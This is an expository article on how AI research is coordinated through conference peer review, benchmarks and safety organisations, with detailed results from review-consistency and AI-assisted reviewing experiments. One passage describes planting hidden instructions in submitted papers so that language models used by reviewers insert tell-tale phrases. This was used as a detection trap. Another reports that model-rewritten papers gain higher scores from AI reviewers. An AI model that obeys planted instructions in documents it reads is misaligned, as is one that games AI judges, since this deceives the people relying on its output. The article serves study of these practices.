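# How conferences, benchmarks and safety organisations coordinate AI research

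## The institutions and how they coordinate a research field

Artificial intelligence (AI) research has no central authority. University groups, companies, nonprofits and governments choose their own problems and decide when to publish. Shared institutions provide what coordination there is, mostly without giving orders. They lead independent researchers to work on compatible problems, use compatible standards and draw on shared information.

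Three kinds of institution coordinate AI research. Conferences select papers and bring their authors together. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, let people compare AI systems. Safety organisations, which work mainly to reduce harm from AI systems, test models, propose research agendas and address governments and the public. Nobody designed the three to fit together, and they overlap a good deal. For example, the largest conference has a track for papers about datasets and evaluation, and safety organisations write their own benchmarks.

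### The three families

The main credential in AI is a conference paper, rather than a journal article as in most sciences. The three most important conferences are the yearly meetings of NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). All three use peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper before the conference accepts it. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, the main track that year had 20,518 reviewers. They worked under 1,663 area chairs, the senior researchers who weigh a paper's reviews and recommend a decision, and 199 senior area chairs. The main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers, or 24.52%.

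Three other institutions work alongside the conferences. arXiv is a free server where authors post papers before peer review, or without it. The big conferences use the OpenReview website to collect submissions, reviews and replies. Journals review papers all year round, and conferences now include some journal papers in their programmes. NeurIPS (2026) included 88 in its December programme, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

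Benchmarks need much less organisation. A university group, a company or a government agency writes a test, publishes it and may also keep a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by score. No one licenses benchmarks, and a test becomes a standard only when enough people report results on it.

Safety organisations are the most varied group. Research nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for AI Safety publish studies and try to bring others into the field. Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test developers' models, and a few now send staff to work inside the companies. Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute do similar testing. Companies exchange safety information through an association, the Frontier Model Forum. Researchers also use online forums, chiefly LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, to post work that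 might never go to a conference.

### Where they came from

Fesenmaier's *How Caltech Launched a Leading AI Conference* traces NeurIPS to a 1982 workshop at the California Institute of Technology, where Yaser Abu-Mostafa gathered 75 people to discuss John Hopfield's new model of an artificial neural network. About 600 scientists came to the first full conference, in Denver in November 1987. Abu-Mostafa chaired the programme and was so strict that he nearly rejected a paper by a member of the organising team and allowed himself only a poster.

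In the same year, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, was changing how it judged speech recognition. Pallett, who worked at the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, set out a plan in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* to try systems on selected recordings from a shared database and on "live talkers". The general method became known as the Common Task Framework. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits DARPA's money and authority with making it the norm in AI. The idea was older. Bill Highleyman had outlined many of the principles in a 1959 thesis on handwritten characters and had posted his data to other researchers, but he had no funder who could make everyone use the method.

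Even with DARPA's support, the method took years to spread. Senior language-technology researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) recalled that the field was once centred on a few US institutions and funded by "patient money", DARPA grants with no required deliverables. Some thought benchmarks caught on because researchers could no longer follow progress through people they knew. One blamed Anthony Tether, who took over DARPA in 2001, for a "show me the metrics" regime.

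ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs released in 2009, became the best-known benchmark of the next decade. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won the yearly ImageNet contest by a wide margin, which gave researchers evidence that it worked. Its developers presented it to an audience at NeurIPS that December.

The safety organisations have a separate origin. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000, and Oxford University opened its Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. Their early work on AI circulated more on websites and forums than at machine learning conferences, which helps explain why the safety field still has its own venues. The UK and US governments announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley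 Park.

### One paper's path through a conference

The 2026 NeurIPS cycle is broadly typical of other conferences, though the details vary. The main-track handbook for authors and reviewers describes the steps (NeurIPS, 2026).

Before submitting to NeurIPS, every author needs an OpenReview profile listing employers and past publications, which the organisers use to find conflicts of interest. The call for papers set deadlines of 4 May for abstracts and 6 May for full papers. The main text may be up to nine pages long and must not identify its authors, because reviewing is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not learn one another's names. Authors also choose a contribution type, such as theory or negative results, and reviewers are supposed to adjust their criteria to match. The organisers may desk-reject a paper that breaks the rules on length or anonymity, which means turning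 it down before it goes to reviewers.

The anonymity is incomplete by design. Authors may post the same paper on arXiv under their own names during review, and the organisers only tell reviewers not to look for it. Posting the paper gives authors a public date stamp and lets the field see the work months earlier.

Reviewers then bid for the papers they would like to read, and a matching system assigns papers partly based on those bids. Conflict-of-interest rules keep a paper away from its authors' relatives, their doctoral advisers and students, and anyone who has shared an employer or written a research article with them in the last three years. The 2025 chairs relied less on bids because friends can bid for each other's papers, but NeurIPS concedes that heavier use of the matching software probably introduced errors of a different kind.

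Each reviewer then writes a critique and scores the paper from one to four on each of quality, clarity, significance and originality, and from one to six overall. Reviewers also rate their own confidence from one to five, where a three, "fairly confident", covers a reviewer who did not check the mathematics carefully. They need not read the supplementary material or run the authors' code. Acceptance therefore means that a few informed readers found the paper convincing, which is much weaker evidence than a reproduction of the result.

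Before the authors respond to the reviews, the area chair writes an initial meta-review summarising the objections that would have to be resolved for the paper to be accepted. Authors can then reply to each review in up to 10,000 characters. They may report new results but may not revise the paper. At first, the reviewers and area chair cannot see the replies. Once they can, they may question the authors, and they then continue the discussion among themselves.

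An area chair may overrule the reviewers even when they are unanimous, though NeurIPS asks for a justification as thorough as a full review. A senior area chair compares standards across roughly ten area chairs. In 2025, some papers were accepted because an area chair argued for them against the reviewers, and some highly rated papers were rejected because an area chair found a serious problem late.

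Authors heard the outcome on 24 September. NeurIPS makes the reviews of accepted papers public without the reviewers' names, and the authors add a funding statement and a plain-language summary. At least one author must register to attend in person, and the paper is shown as a poster in Sydney, Atlanta or Paris in December. If nobody presents it, NeurIPS can withdraw the acceptance.

### How a benchmark coordinates people who never meet

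A conference needs thousands of people to read one another's work, while a benchmark needs only a file of questions and a rule for marking them. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt reduces the method to a single trick: splitting the data into a training set, which model builders can use however they like, and a test set, which is used to rank their models.

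The simplest scoring rule is accuracy, the fraction of questions the model answers correctly. With enough questions, luck has little effect on the score. MMLU, an often-quoted multiple-choice test, has 14,042 questions, so for a model that scores 90% the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 14,042), about a quarter of a percentage point. Two laboratories can each run the test, publish their scores and see who is ahead without contacting each other. Each can also see which published method produced the better score and build on it.

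All this assumes that developers have not fitted their models to the test. The textbook safeguard is for organisers to keep the test answers hidden and score the predictions that entrants send in. In practice, many benchmark makers publish the test questions and answers online. The image benchmarks of the 2010s mostly remained useful despite this, although statistical theory predicted otherwise. Hardt's explanation is that a model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but the ranking of models carries over much better. When researchers retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on ImageNot, a dataset deliberately unlike ImageNet in everything but size, they got the same ranking.

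Language models have weakened that defence. They train on huge scrapes of the web, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the test, or of material like it, was in a model's training data. A worse model may score higher because it trained on more of this material. Hardt suggests training every model on the same task-specific data just before the comparison, to even out this advantage. In benchmarks that merge many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models can also change the order at the top. Developers also have commercial reasons to game leaderboards.

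An older complaint is that benchmarks coordinate research too well. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports an argument by Koch and Peterson that the pursuit of top scores produced a scientific monoculture. Several families of methods, including support vector machines, faded quickly after about 2014, and Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to benchmarks that suited deep learning, where more data and computing power reliably raise the score. Deep learning was also better at many things people wanted done, so we can't tell from the decline alone how much each cause contributed. Conference organisers have a similar worry. NeurIPS reminds area chairs that new approaches cannot be expected to match the best existing results at first, and that reviewers often treat unfashionable subjects unfairly. The researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* were sharply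 divided about benchmarks, and one said that comparing results on them "really brought people together to exchange ideas".

### Five functions

*The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives conferences four goals: advancing research, spreading results, building a community and widening participation. These goals suit conferences, but they don't obviously cover what a leaderboard does or a safety organisation's advice to a government. Comparing conferences, benchmarks and safety organisations requires a different list, with five functions.

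Conferences certify quality by telling others that a paper meets a standard. Outside evaluators and government institutes have started to do something similar for models, with far fewer people and no agreed pass mark. Benchmarks are the main way the field decides what counts as progress, and funders and reviewers reinforce them by asking for higher scores. A paper can meet a conference's standard without improving a benchmark score, as is often the case for a sound proof about an unpopular algorithm.

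Published work is easy to pool because anyone can read it on arXiv and OpenReview, but it is much harder to pool information that companies keep private, such as tests of unreleased models or reports of security failures. The Frontier Model Forum and the government institutes exist partly to pass this information between parties who would not otherwise share it.

Workshops, the smaller meetings attached to a conference, are one of the more visible ways to set a field's agenda by steering attention towards some problems and away from others. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals, each of which had at least two reviewers. The organisers considered the balance among research areas, applications and theory as well as the reviews, so a proposal's chances depended partly on how crowded its subject was.

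Conferences speak to the public on a small scale, through plain-language summaries and education grants. NeurIPS (2026), for example, chose six grant recipients from 134 applications. Safety organisations speak to the public much more, through open letters, expert reports and testimony, but it is less clear whom they speak for.

### What makes an institution good at its job

Accuracy is the obvious criterion, but it is hard to measure. There is no answer key for the quality of a paper, so researchers usually check whether two committees would reach the same verdict. For a benchmark, the equivalent of accuracy is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. A test can lack construct validity even if it gives the same ranking every time.

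Conferences must balance the speed of peer review against its accuracy. In 2026, NeurIPS took twenty weeks from the full-paper deadline to decisions, and posters go up about seven months after the deadline. Chen and colleagues estimate that much AI research stays useful for less than seven months. When authors asked in 2025 for a chance to answer objections that area chairs had raised late, NeurIPS refused because it estimated that doing this fairly would add weeks to the timetable.

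How open a research field is to newcomers depends on small rules as much as on principle. Someone without an institutional email address may wait up to two weeks for an OpenReview profile, and attending a conference in person, where that is required, costs some authors far more than others. A public benchmark requires neither a profile nor travel, though competing on one can take computing power that few newcomers have.

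It is hard to keep conferences, benchmarks and safety organisations independent of the people and companies they judge. Conference reviewers are often authors with papers in the same pool. Hardt is drawn to the claim that benchmarks favour large technology companies. Outside evaluators need access to models, and only the developers can grant it.

A neutral forum is a body that rival parties accept as fair and that no developer, funder or government with a stake in its findings controls. Independence alone is not enough, because a panel with no ties to industry could still have no effect if companies withheld their models or a foreign government dismissed its findings. DARPA could avoid this problem because it paid for the research and could make measured results a condition of funding. No single funder has that leverage over today's AI developers, so a neutral forum would have to win the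 consent of rival parties some other way.

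## Experiments on how conferences select papers

In a consistency experiment, organisers send the same papers to two independent committees and count how often the committees agree. NeurIPS has done this twice, in 2014 and 2021. Other conferences have tested particular changes, such as giving reviewers help from a language model or asking authors to rank their own papers.

### Two committees, the same papers

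Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired the NeurIPS programme in 2014, when the conference received 1,678 submissions. They picked about a tenth of these at random for two committees to review. They assigned reviewers to the committees at random, but divided the area chairs by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise. Authors had to answer both sets of reviews, and the conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it. Lawrence had predicted that the committees would disagree on 20% of the papers, and Cortes 25%. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9%.

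The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They gave each chosen paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split these people at random between two copies of the paper. Neither group knew a second copy existed. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023), Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues analysed the 882 duplicated papers that were still under review when authors received their first comments.

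| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated papers analysed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Papers only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Rate of conflicting decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Rate expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of acceptances that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |

The last row can be compared with chance. If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers by lottery, the second would accept about a quarter of the first committee's list. At NeurIPS it accepted about half, so the committees agreed more than they would have by chance, but far from completely. The 2014 figure is uncertain by itself because it is based on only 87 acceptances, and Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range for the shared portion at roughly 38% to 64%. The 2021 experiment had 401 acceptances and almost the same result.

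The overall rate of disagreement looks lower because both committees reject most papers and agree about many of the weak ones. In 2021, when one committee rejected a paper, the other accepted it only 14.9% of the time.

Many of the conflicts were over borderline papers. The 2021 chairs showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. In 48% of the answers, they called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by the original decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. If borderline calls count as agreement, the rate of conflict falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. Some of the remaining conflicts are more worrying. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed, and on 24 papers the committees were each unanimous but reached opposite verdicts.

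The committees agreed least about which papers to honour. NeurIPS picks a small share of its accepted papers for a talk or a "spotlight". In 2021 one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for these honours and the other picked 25, with only three in common. About one would be expected by chance. In 26 of those 54 choices, the other committee had rejected the paper. Chairs consider a paper's interest to a broad audience as well as its scores when they choose talks, which may make the choice more subjective. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a more selective conference would be more reliable. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that accepting far fewer papers would probably make decisions more arbitrary, while accepting more would change little.

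Taking part also changed how some authors behaved. In 50 cases, they replied only to the reviews of whichever copy of their paper had the higher average score. This could have increased the disagreement between the decisions on the two copies, but probably not by much, because only two of those 50 papers were accepted.

The two NeurIPS experiments give no sign that reviewing became noisier as the conference grew, though many researchers believed it had. Submissions rose more than fivefold between the experiments. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) looked for a trend at ICLR without duplicating any reviews, by fitting a statistical model to the public scores of papers from 2017 to 2025 and simulating two committees. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend over time. Huang also checked the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. It predicted 21.9% disagreement,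 but the actual figure, excluding withdrawn papers, was 26.6%, so the ICLR estimates are probably a little low.

### What more reviews would buy

If individual reviews are noisy, the obvious remedy is to collect more of them. A simple model can be used to estimate how much this would help. Suppose that true quality has a variance of 1 across papers, and that each reviewer's score is the paper's true quality plus an independent error with a variance of 2.45. Error then accounts for most of the variance in individual scores.

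Averaging the scores of k reviewers leaves the quality unchanged and divides the variance of the error by k. The panel's mean score then has a variance of 1 + 2.45/k. Two separate panels have only the paper's quality in common, so the covariance of their mean scores is 1, and the correlation between them is:

1 / (1 + 2.45/k)

This gives 0.29 for panels of one reviewer, 0.55 for three and 0.77 for eight. Reaching 0.9 would take about 22 reviewers per paper.

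In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) chose the figure of 2.45 so that panels of three would correlate at 0.55, the correlation that Cortes and Lawrence found between the two committees' mean scores in 2014. The match at three reviewers is therefore no evidence for the model. The overlap between accepted lists is a better test, because Arbuzov and colleagues did not fit the model to it. The model's committees shared 50.5% of their accepted lists, close to the real figure.

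Cortes and Lawrence estimated that reviewers were more reliable. After correcting for reviewers who mark everyone harshly or generously, they attributed about half of the variation in scores to the paper and half to the individual reviewer's opinion. In the formula above, that gives an error variance of about 1 and a correlation of about 0.75 between panels of three. The real committees agreed much less than that. One likely reason is that reviewers of the same paper read each other's comments and move closer together. Huang points out that estimates from a statistical model then misattribute this convergence to shared insight into the paper.

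Whichever estimate is right, each extra review raises the correlation by less than the one before. Going from one reviewer to three raises it by 0.26, while going from three to eight adds only 0.22. At the size of NeurIPS's main track in 2025, those five extra reviewers per paper would mean about 108,000 more reviews, or more than five extra for every reviewer.

Arbuzov and colleagues also simulated giving each paper eight reviews. A paper that belongs in the top 10%, but just below the top 3%, would be accepted 90% of the time instead of 74%. A paper in the top 0.5% would become a talk or spotlight only 43% of the time, up from 37%, because the chairs who choose the talks add their own noise, which more reviews cannot remove.

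### Agreement and correctness

"Quality" in this model means whatever independent reviewers' scores have in common, which could be sound judgement or a shared fashion or prejudice. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers according to how many references they contain. The committees would agree perfectly and still choose badly. Cortes and Lawrence also argue that, if committees are bound to make mistakes, it may be better for them to make different ones. If one committee wrongly rejects an unusual paper, the next might then accept it, whereas committees that shared a prejudice against it would all reject it.

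Reviewers have shared blind spots. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment at a large machine learning conference in which someone deliberately inserted a flaw into a paper. Only one of 79 human reviews identified it.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but at only 0.15 with human scores. A conference that replaced its reviewers with these systems might therefore do well in a consistency experiment even if the scores were wrong. Authors could also game the reviews. When Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers without adding any science, the AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average.

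The best available check on whether reviewers' decisions were correct is how the papers fare later. Cortes and Lawrence checked this seven years after their experiment, using citations as a rough measure of influence. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores had no significant correlation with later citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). The correlation was 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence traced. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

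Cortes and Lawrence think reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but poor at telling which of the good ones would matter. Some of the difference is probably statistical, since accepted papers all have fairly high scores and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Papers on popular subjects also tend to get more citations, and citation counts are little evidence of whether a proof is right. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted citations better than their quality scores did (0.25), perhaps because clear papers make reviewers more confident and attract more readers. Cortes and Lawrence suggested separate scores for clarity, rigour, significance and originality, which is close to what NeurIPS now collects.

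### Authors' rankings of their own papers

Conferences could also reduce noise by asking authors to rank their own submissions. Many AI researchers submit several papers to the same conference, and they presumably have some idea which is best. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,342 such rankings, covering 2,592 papers.

The Isotonic Mechanism uses these rankings to adjust the reviewers' scores. It makes the scores fit the author's order with the smallest possible change, measured by the sum of the squared changes. Suppose an author's four papers receive 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author ranks the third paper above the second. The mechanism replaces the 7 and the 4 with 5.5 each and keeps the other two scores. Because it uses only the order, the result is not affected if an author overrates all of their papers equally. This matters because authors surveyed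 at NeurIPS in 2021 typically gave their papers a 70% chance of acceptance, when the real rate was about 26%.

To test the method, Su and colleagues picked one review score at random for each paper, adjusted it using the author's ranking, and compared the result with the average of the paper's other scores. The adjustment reduced the mean squared error by about 21%, from 2.57 to 2.02. ICML also accepted a larger share of the papers that authors ranked highest (about 38%) than of those they ranked lowest (26%).

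The test has the same weakness as the consistency experiments, since it measures a score's accuracy by its closeness to other reviewers' scores. A follow-up, *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025), partly addresses this by showing that authors' rankings also predicted citations over the next 16 months. The 21% gain is also measured from a single review. Real committees average three or four reviews, which leaves less noise to remove, so the gain in practice would probably be smaller.

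A bigger doubt is whether authors would stay honest if their rankings affected decisions. ICML told them in advance that the rankings would not, and only 30.4% of authors completed the survey. With decisions at stake, a professor might favour a student who needs a job, or an author might rank a safe paper low to lift a borderline one. Conferences recur every year, so authors could learn which tactics work. Su and colleagues therefore proposed cautious uses, such as flagging decisions for a second look or deciding which papers need an extra reviewer.

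Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rejoinder*, describe a randomised experiment at ICML 2026 in which the adjusted scores were used in decisions. Two of them were organisers of that conference. In May, the team expected to report the findings later in the year.

### Language models as reviewers' assistants

Reviewers have also started to use language models, with or without permission, and two large trials have measured the effects. In the first, at ICLR 2025, the model only commented on reviews, and the reviewers still judged the papers themselves.

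For *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) built a system in which five instances of a language model drafted, merged and checked suggestions for reviewers. It looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper had already answered, and unprofessional remarks. For example, if a reviewer only called the experiments unconvincing, the system might suggest naming a test that would be more convincing. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the suggestions, and the reviewer could ignore them.

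Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews for this treatment. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two researchers compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases, though these cases came from reviews that incorporated most of the suggestions. Authors wrote 6% longer replies. Average scores did not change significantly. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The suggestions seem to have made reviews more useful to authors without changing which papers were accepted. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had used the system and found tensions as well as benefits.

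ICML 2026 tested what happens when reviewers can use language models themselves. The previous year's conference had banned this. For 2026 the organisers wrote two policies:

- The conservative policy kept the ban at every stage of reviewing.
- The permissive policy let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text. They could not ask it to assess the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, or draft the review.

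Authors could insist on the ban, and did for 29.4% of the 23,918 main-track papers. Half of the reviewers had no preference, and the rest favoured the permissive policy by about two to one.

Kim and colleagues ran two randomised comparisons without overriding anyone's stated wishes. In the first, they took the 16,877 papers whose authors would accept either policy and moved a random tenth of them to the ban. In the second, they randomly assigned 1,920 willing reviewers to one of the two policies and compared reviews of 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group.

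The policies made almost no difference to the outcome. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of those under the permissive policy. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale, and reviewers were about equally confident. When reviewers from both groups judged the same paper, their scores differed by an average of 0.002 points.

Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer. Area chairs rated them slightly higher when the comparison was between different papers, but not when it was between reviews of the same paper. Length explained about half of the small advantage. An experiment at NeurIPS 2022 had already shown that people give higher marks to reviews padded with useless text, so the ratings are weak evidence of better reviewing. Reviewers were much more enthusiastic, with 76.2% of those who used a model saying it had improved their reviews.

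In an anonymous survey after the decisions, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway. Among those under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one disallowed use, such as brainstorming criticisms or drafting part of the review. Reviewers who broke the rules often blamed heavy workloads or uncertainty about what was allowed. The survey had 1,486 respondents and excluded reviewers ICML had already caught, so the true rates could be higher.

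ICML caught reviewers who broke its ban on using language models by hiding instructions in the papers under the ban. The instructions were for a language model to include two particular phrases in its output. The phrases turned up in about 1.5% of the reviews, a small fraction of the use that reviewers later admitted to. ICML desk-rejected 497 papers by authors who had broken the ban as reviewers.

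The rule-breaking also limits what we can conclude from the near-zero effects, because Kim and colleagues compared two rules, and both groups contained people who used language models. Pangram, a classifier of AI-generated text, labelled 48.2% of reviews by people randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% in the other group. The ban changed behaviour, but much less than full compliance would have. A conference choosing between these two policies can expect similar decisions from either. It's harder to predict what would happen if reviewers stopped using language models entirely, or left the whole review to them.

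NeurIPS set up its own trial in 2026. It should give a cleaner comparison because the model is built into the reviewing website. For each paper, the organisers randomly assign a reviewer to work without help, use the model freely, or use it with more structured guidance.

Researchers disagree about how much AI should do in peer review. Baumann and colleagues argue that today's systems should not write reviews at all. Wei, Holt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want the field to make building AI assistance an urgent priority, including tools that check claims against the literature and help area chairs compare reviews. But they also want people to keep the final judgement, so the two positions are closer than they sound. The trials so far support modest help with writing reviews much more strongly than automated verdicts.

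### The case for keeping peer review

Because the results are this noisy, some researchers ask whether the field should abandon peer review and let readers decide. Leading AI companies already release much of their research as reports without waiting for a conference, and the field could instead sort papers by the attention they get on social media and code-sharing sites.

Su and colleagues reject this idea. They treat peer review as estimating a paper's quality from imperfect measurements. Papers vary enormously in quality, and an ordinary reader cannot evaluate every new one, so someone has to filter them. They see noise in reviews as a reason to improve the estimate with better statistics and extra information, such as authors' rankings of their own papers. The large number of submissions makes filtering harder, but it also makes readers depend on it more. They would let AI do limited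 tasks that people can check, while humans remain responsible for the final judgement.

This is a good argument for having some filter, but it doesn't show that committees are the best one, because none of these experiments included a group of papers that readers sorted without a committee. Popularity has faults too, since well-known authors start with an audience and coordinated promotion can make a paper look more successful than it is. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention a compromise in which reviewers check only whether a paper is technically correct and readers judge its importance. None of the experiments tested that either.

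Organisers can reliably measure noise in reviewing and the effects of a policy by randomising who reads a paper or which tools reviewers may use. But these experiments can't show whether the right research gets done, because they only include papers that people chose to write. If researchers avoid a promising problem because they expect reviewers to dislike it, there is no submission to study.

Noisy decisions could affect those choices through researchers' careers. Cortes and Lawrence warn that universities and companies increasingly judge people by how many papers they have at top conferences. Researchers early in their careers have few papers, so a single decision that another committee would have made differently can matter a lot. Cortes and Lawrence recommend giving these counts less weight, which employers could do without waiting for conferences to fix their reviewing.

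## What submission records and simulations show about overloaded conferences

When researchers' careers depend on how many conference papers they publish, they have a reason to submit more. Submissions have grown so fast that organisers struggle to find enough qualified reviewers. In 2026 several conferences and journals began to limit how much each person may submit.

### Submission totals

| Conference | Submissions | Who counted |
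|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 | 9,122 | Conference organisers |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | Conference organisers (main track) |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 30,709 | Outside report |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,672 | Outside tracker |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | Conference organisers |
| ICLR 2027 | About 60,000 | Unofficial estimates |
| ICML 2026 | 23,918 | Study of ICML's reviewing (main track) |

Arbuzov and colleagues took the 2026 NeurIPS figure from RIKEN, a Japanese research institute. That figure is 42% higher than the 2025 total. For ICLR, Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics* lists 11,672 submissions in 2025 and 19,814 in 2026. ICLR's own 2026 count is lower, at 19,525, probably because it left out papers that broke its formatting rules.

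The total number of ICLR 2027 submissions is less certain. Hiemstra (2026) put it at 60,000 in a social media post, and Arbuzov and colleagues expected more. Either way, it is about three times the 2026 figure. According to a post by the AI researcher Denny Zhou, which Hiemstra shared, it is also more than ICLR received in all its previous years combined, starting with 67 papers in 2013.

*ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026) gives a total of 24,661 submissions. The table's figure, from Kim and colleagues, covers only the main track, so the other 743 papers were probably in smaller tracks. Submissions to ICML more than doubled in a year, according to *How AI slop is causing a crisis in computer science*, Briefly's summary of a *Nature* article.

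These totals overstate the number of different papers, because authors often resubmit rejected work elsewhere. Many submissions also never reach a decision. At ICLR 2026, authors withdrew 5,042 papers and the chairs desk-rejected 779. The conference accepted 27.4% of all valid submissions, which is the rate it published, and 39% of the 13,763 papers that got a decision.

### How much of the growth comes from AI

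Neither ICLR nor NeurIPS estimates what share of the growth comes from papers written by AI. ICLR's 2027 chairs think much of it came before AI tools were good enough to play a substantive role in research. NeurIPS submissions had already more than doubled between 2020 and 2025. In *What is the purpose of ACL conferences*, Reiter (2026) suspects that much of the growth at the main language-processing conferences comes from the many people who need a set number of papers to start or finish a doctorate, get a job or win promotion.

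AI makes those targets easier to reach. Research in *Science*, cited by Briefly, found productivity gains of up to 89.3% among researchers who adopted language models. That figure is the top of a range, and a researcher who writes more papers with AI's help may still have done real work on each.

AI-text detectors measure this more directly. Pangram, which sells one, ran it on the papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and found that 9% were more than half AI text. That would be about 1,760 papers, while submissions had grown by about 7,850 since the year before. Even if nobody would have written those papers without AI, they would account for only 22% of the rise. The true share could be higher, because researchers can use AI to run experiments and write code for papers they write themselves. ICLR had also removed some AI-generated papers before Pangram ran its detector.

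NeurIPS (2026) reports results from Pangram, an AI-text detector, for its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Pangram flagged at least half of the text in 28.5% of 536 papers from 2025 and in 70.5% of 971 papers from 2026. In samples from the datasets and evaluations track, the share rose from 5.6% to 43.7%.

These increases are large, but they don't show how many extra papers AI produced, because the detector measures how people write, which can change even if they submit the same number of papers. In the position paper track, the number of papers above the halfway mark rose by about 530 and the number below it fell by about 100, for a total rise of 435. Some of the AI-heavy papers therefore probably replaced papers that people would once have written themselves.

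### Invented references and unfinished results

Faulty references are one sign of careless AI use that is easier to check than writing style. Many ICLR 2026 submissions cited documents that did not exist, or gave badly wrong details for real ones. The chairs used software to look up references in databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so area chairs and then the programme chairs checked the flagged references by hand. ICLR rejected a flagged paper only after at least three people had looked at it, and authors could appeal.

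*Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 that contained placeholder results, blank entries or notes about unfinished work. One had a table with the note "All numerical results are hypothetical and must be replaced with actual experimental results." Shah found more examples on arXiv, including a paper whose abstract claimed a 100% success rate in proving theorems. Its table captions described the numbers as a planning scenario, not measured results.

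Shah points out that these notes don't establish whether the authors used AI or meant to mislead anyone. The twenty papers are also only about one in 3,000 of the submissions, but the search would have missed anyone who deleted the note and kept the invented numbers.

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) reports that one of its chief editors picked ten papers that were about to be desk-rejected and asked the people who had submitted them to talk about the work. Most could not answer his questions, whether basic or technical. The editors already doubted these papers, so the result is weak evidence about submissions in general. Still, TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) explains that the journal will use interviews more widely from January 2027. Selected papers will get a full review only after their authors take an automated interview. TMLR will also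 expect more ambitious projects, since AI has made it faster to produce an ordinary paper.

Some reviewers also use AI to save effort. Pangram classified 15,899 of ICLR 2026's reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated. ICLR ran two detectors on the reviews and told area chairs only about those that both flagged as entirely AI-written. The area chairs treated the flag as one sign of a poor review, as they would extreme brevity. This limits the harm from a false alarm but leaves area chairs with more work.

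### The leak at ICLR 2026

ICLR's 2026 review process also had a security breach. During the discussion between authors and reviewers, someone used a flaw in OpenReview's programming interface to collect the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large subset of the papers, and later released them. Reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment followed, and some reviewers felt pressure to change their scores.

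The flaw had existed since the start of the authors' reply period, three weeks earlier, so the chairs could not be sure which reviewers had changed their scores honestly. They froze the discussion, restored every score to its value before the replies and gave each paper a new area chair. The new area chairs had to judge how the discussion would have ended if it had continued normally. ICLR gave them until 6 January, put them in groups of three to consult on hard cases, and let them ask for a lighter workload.

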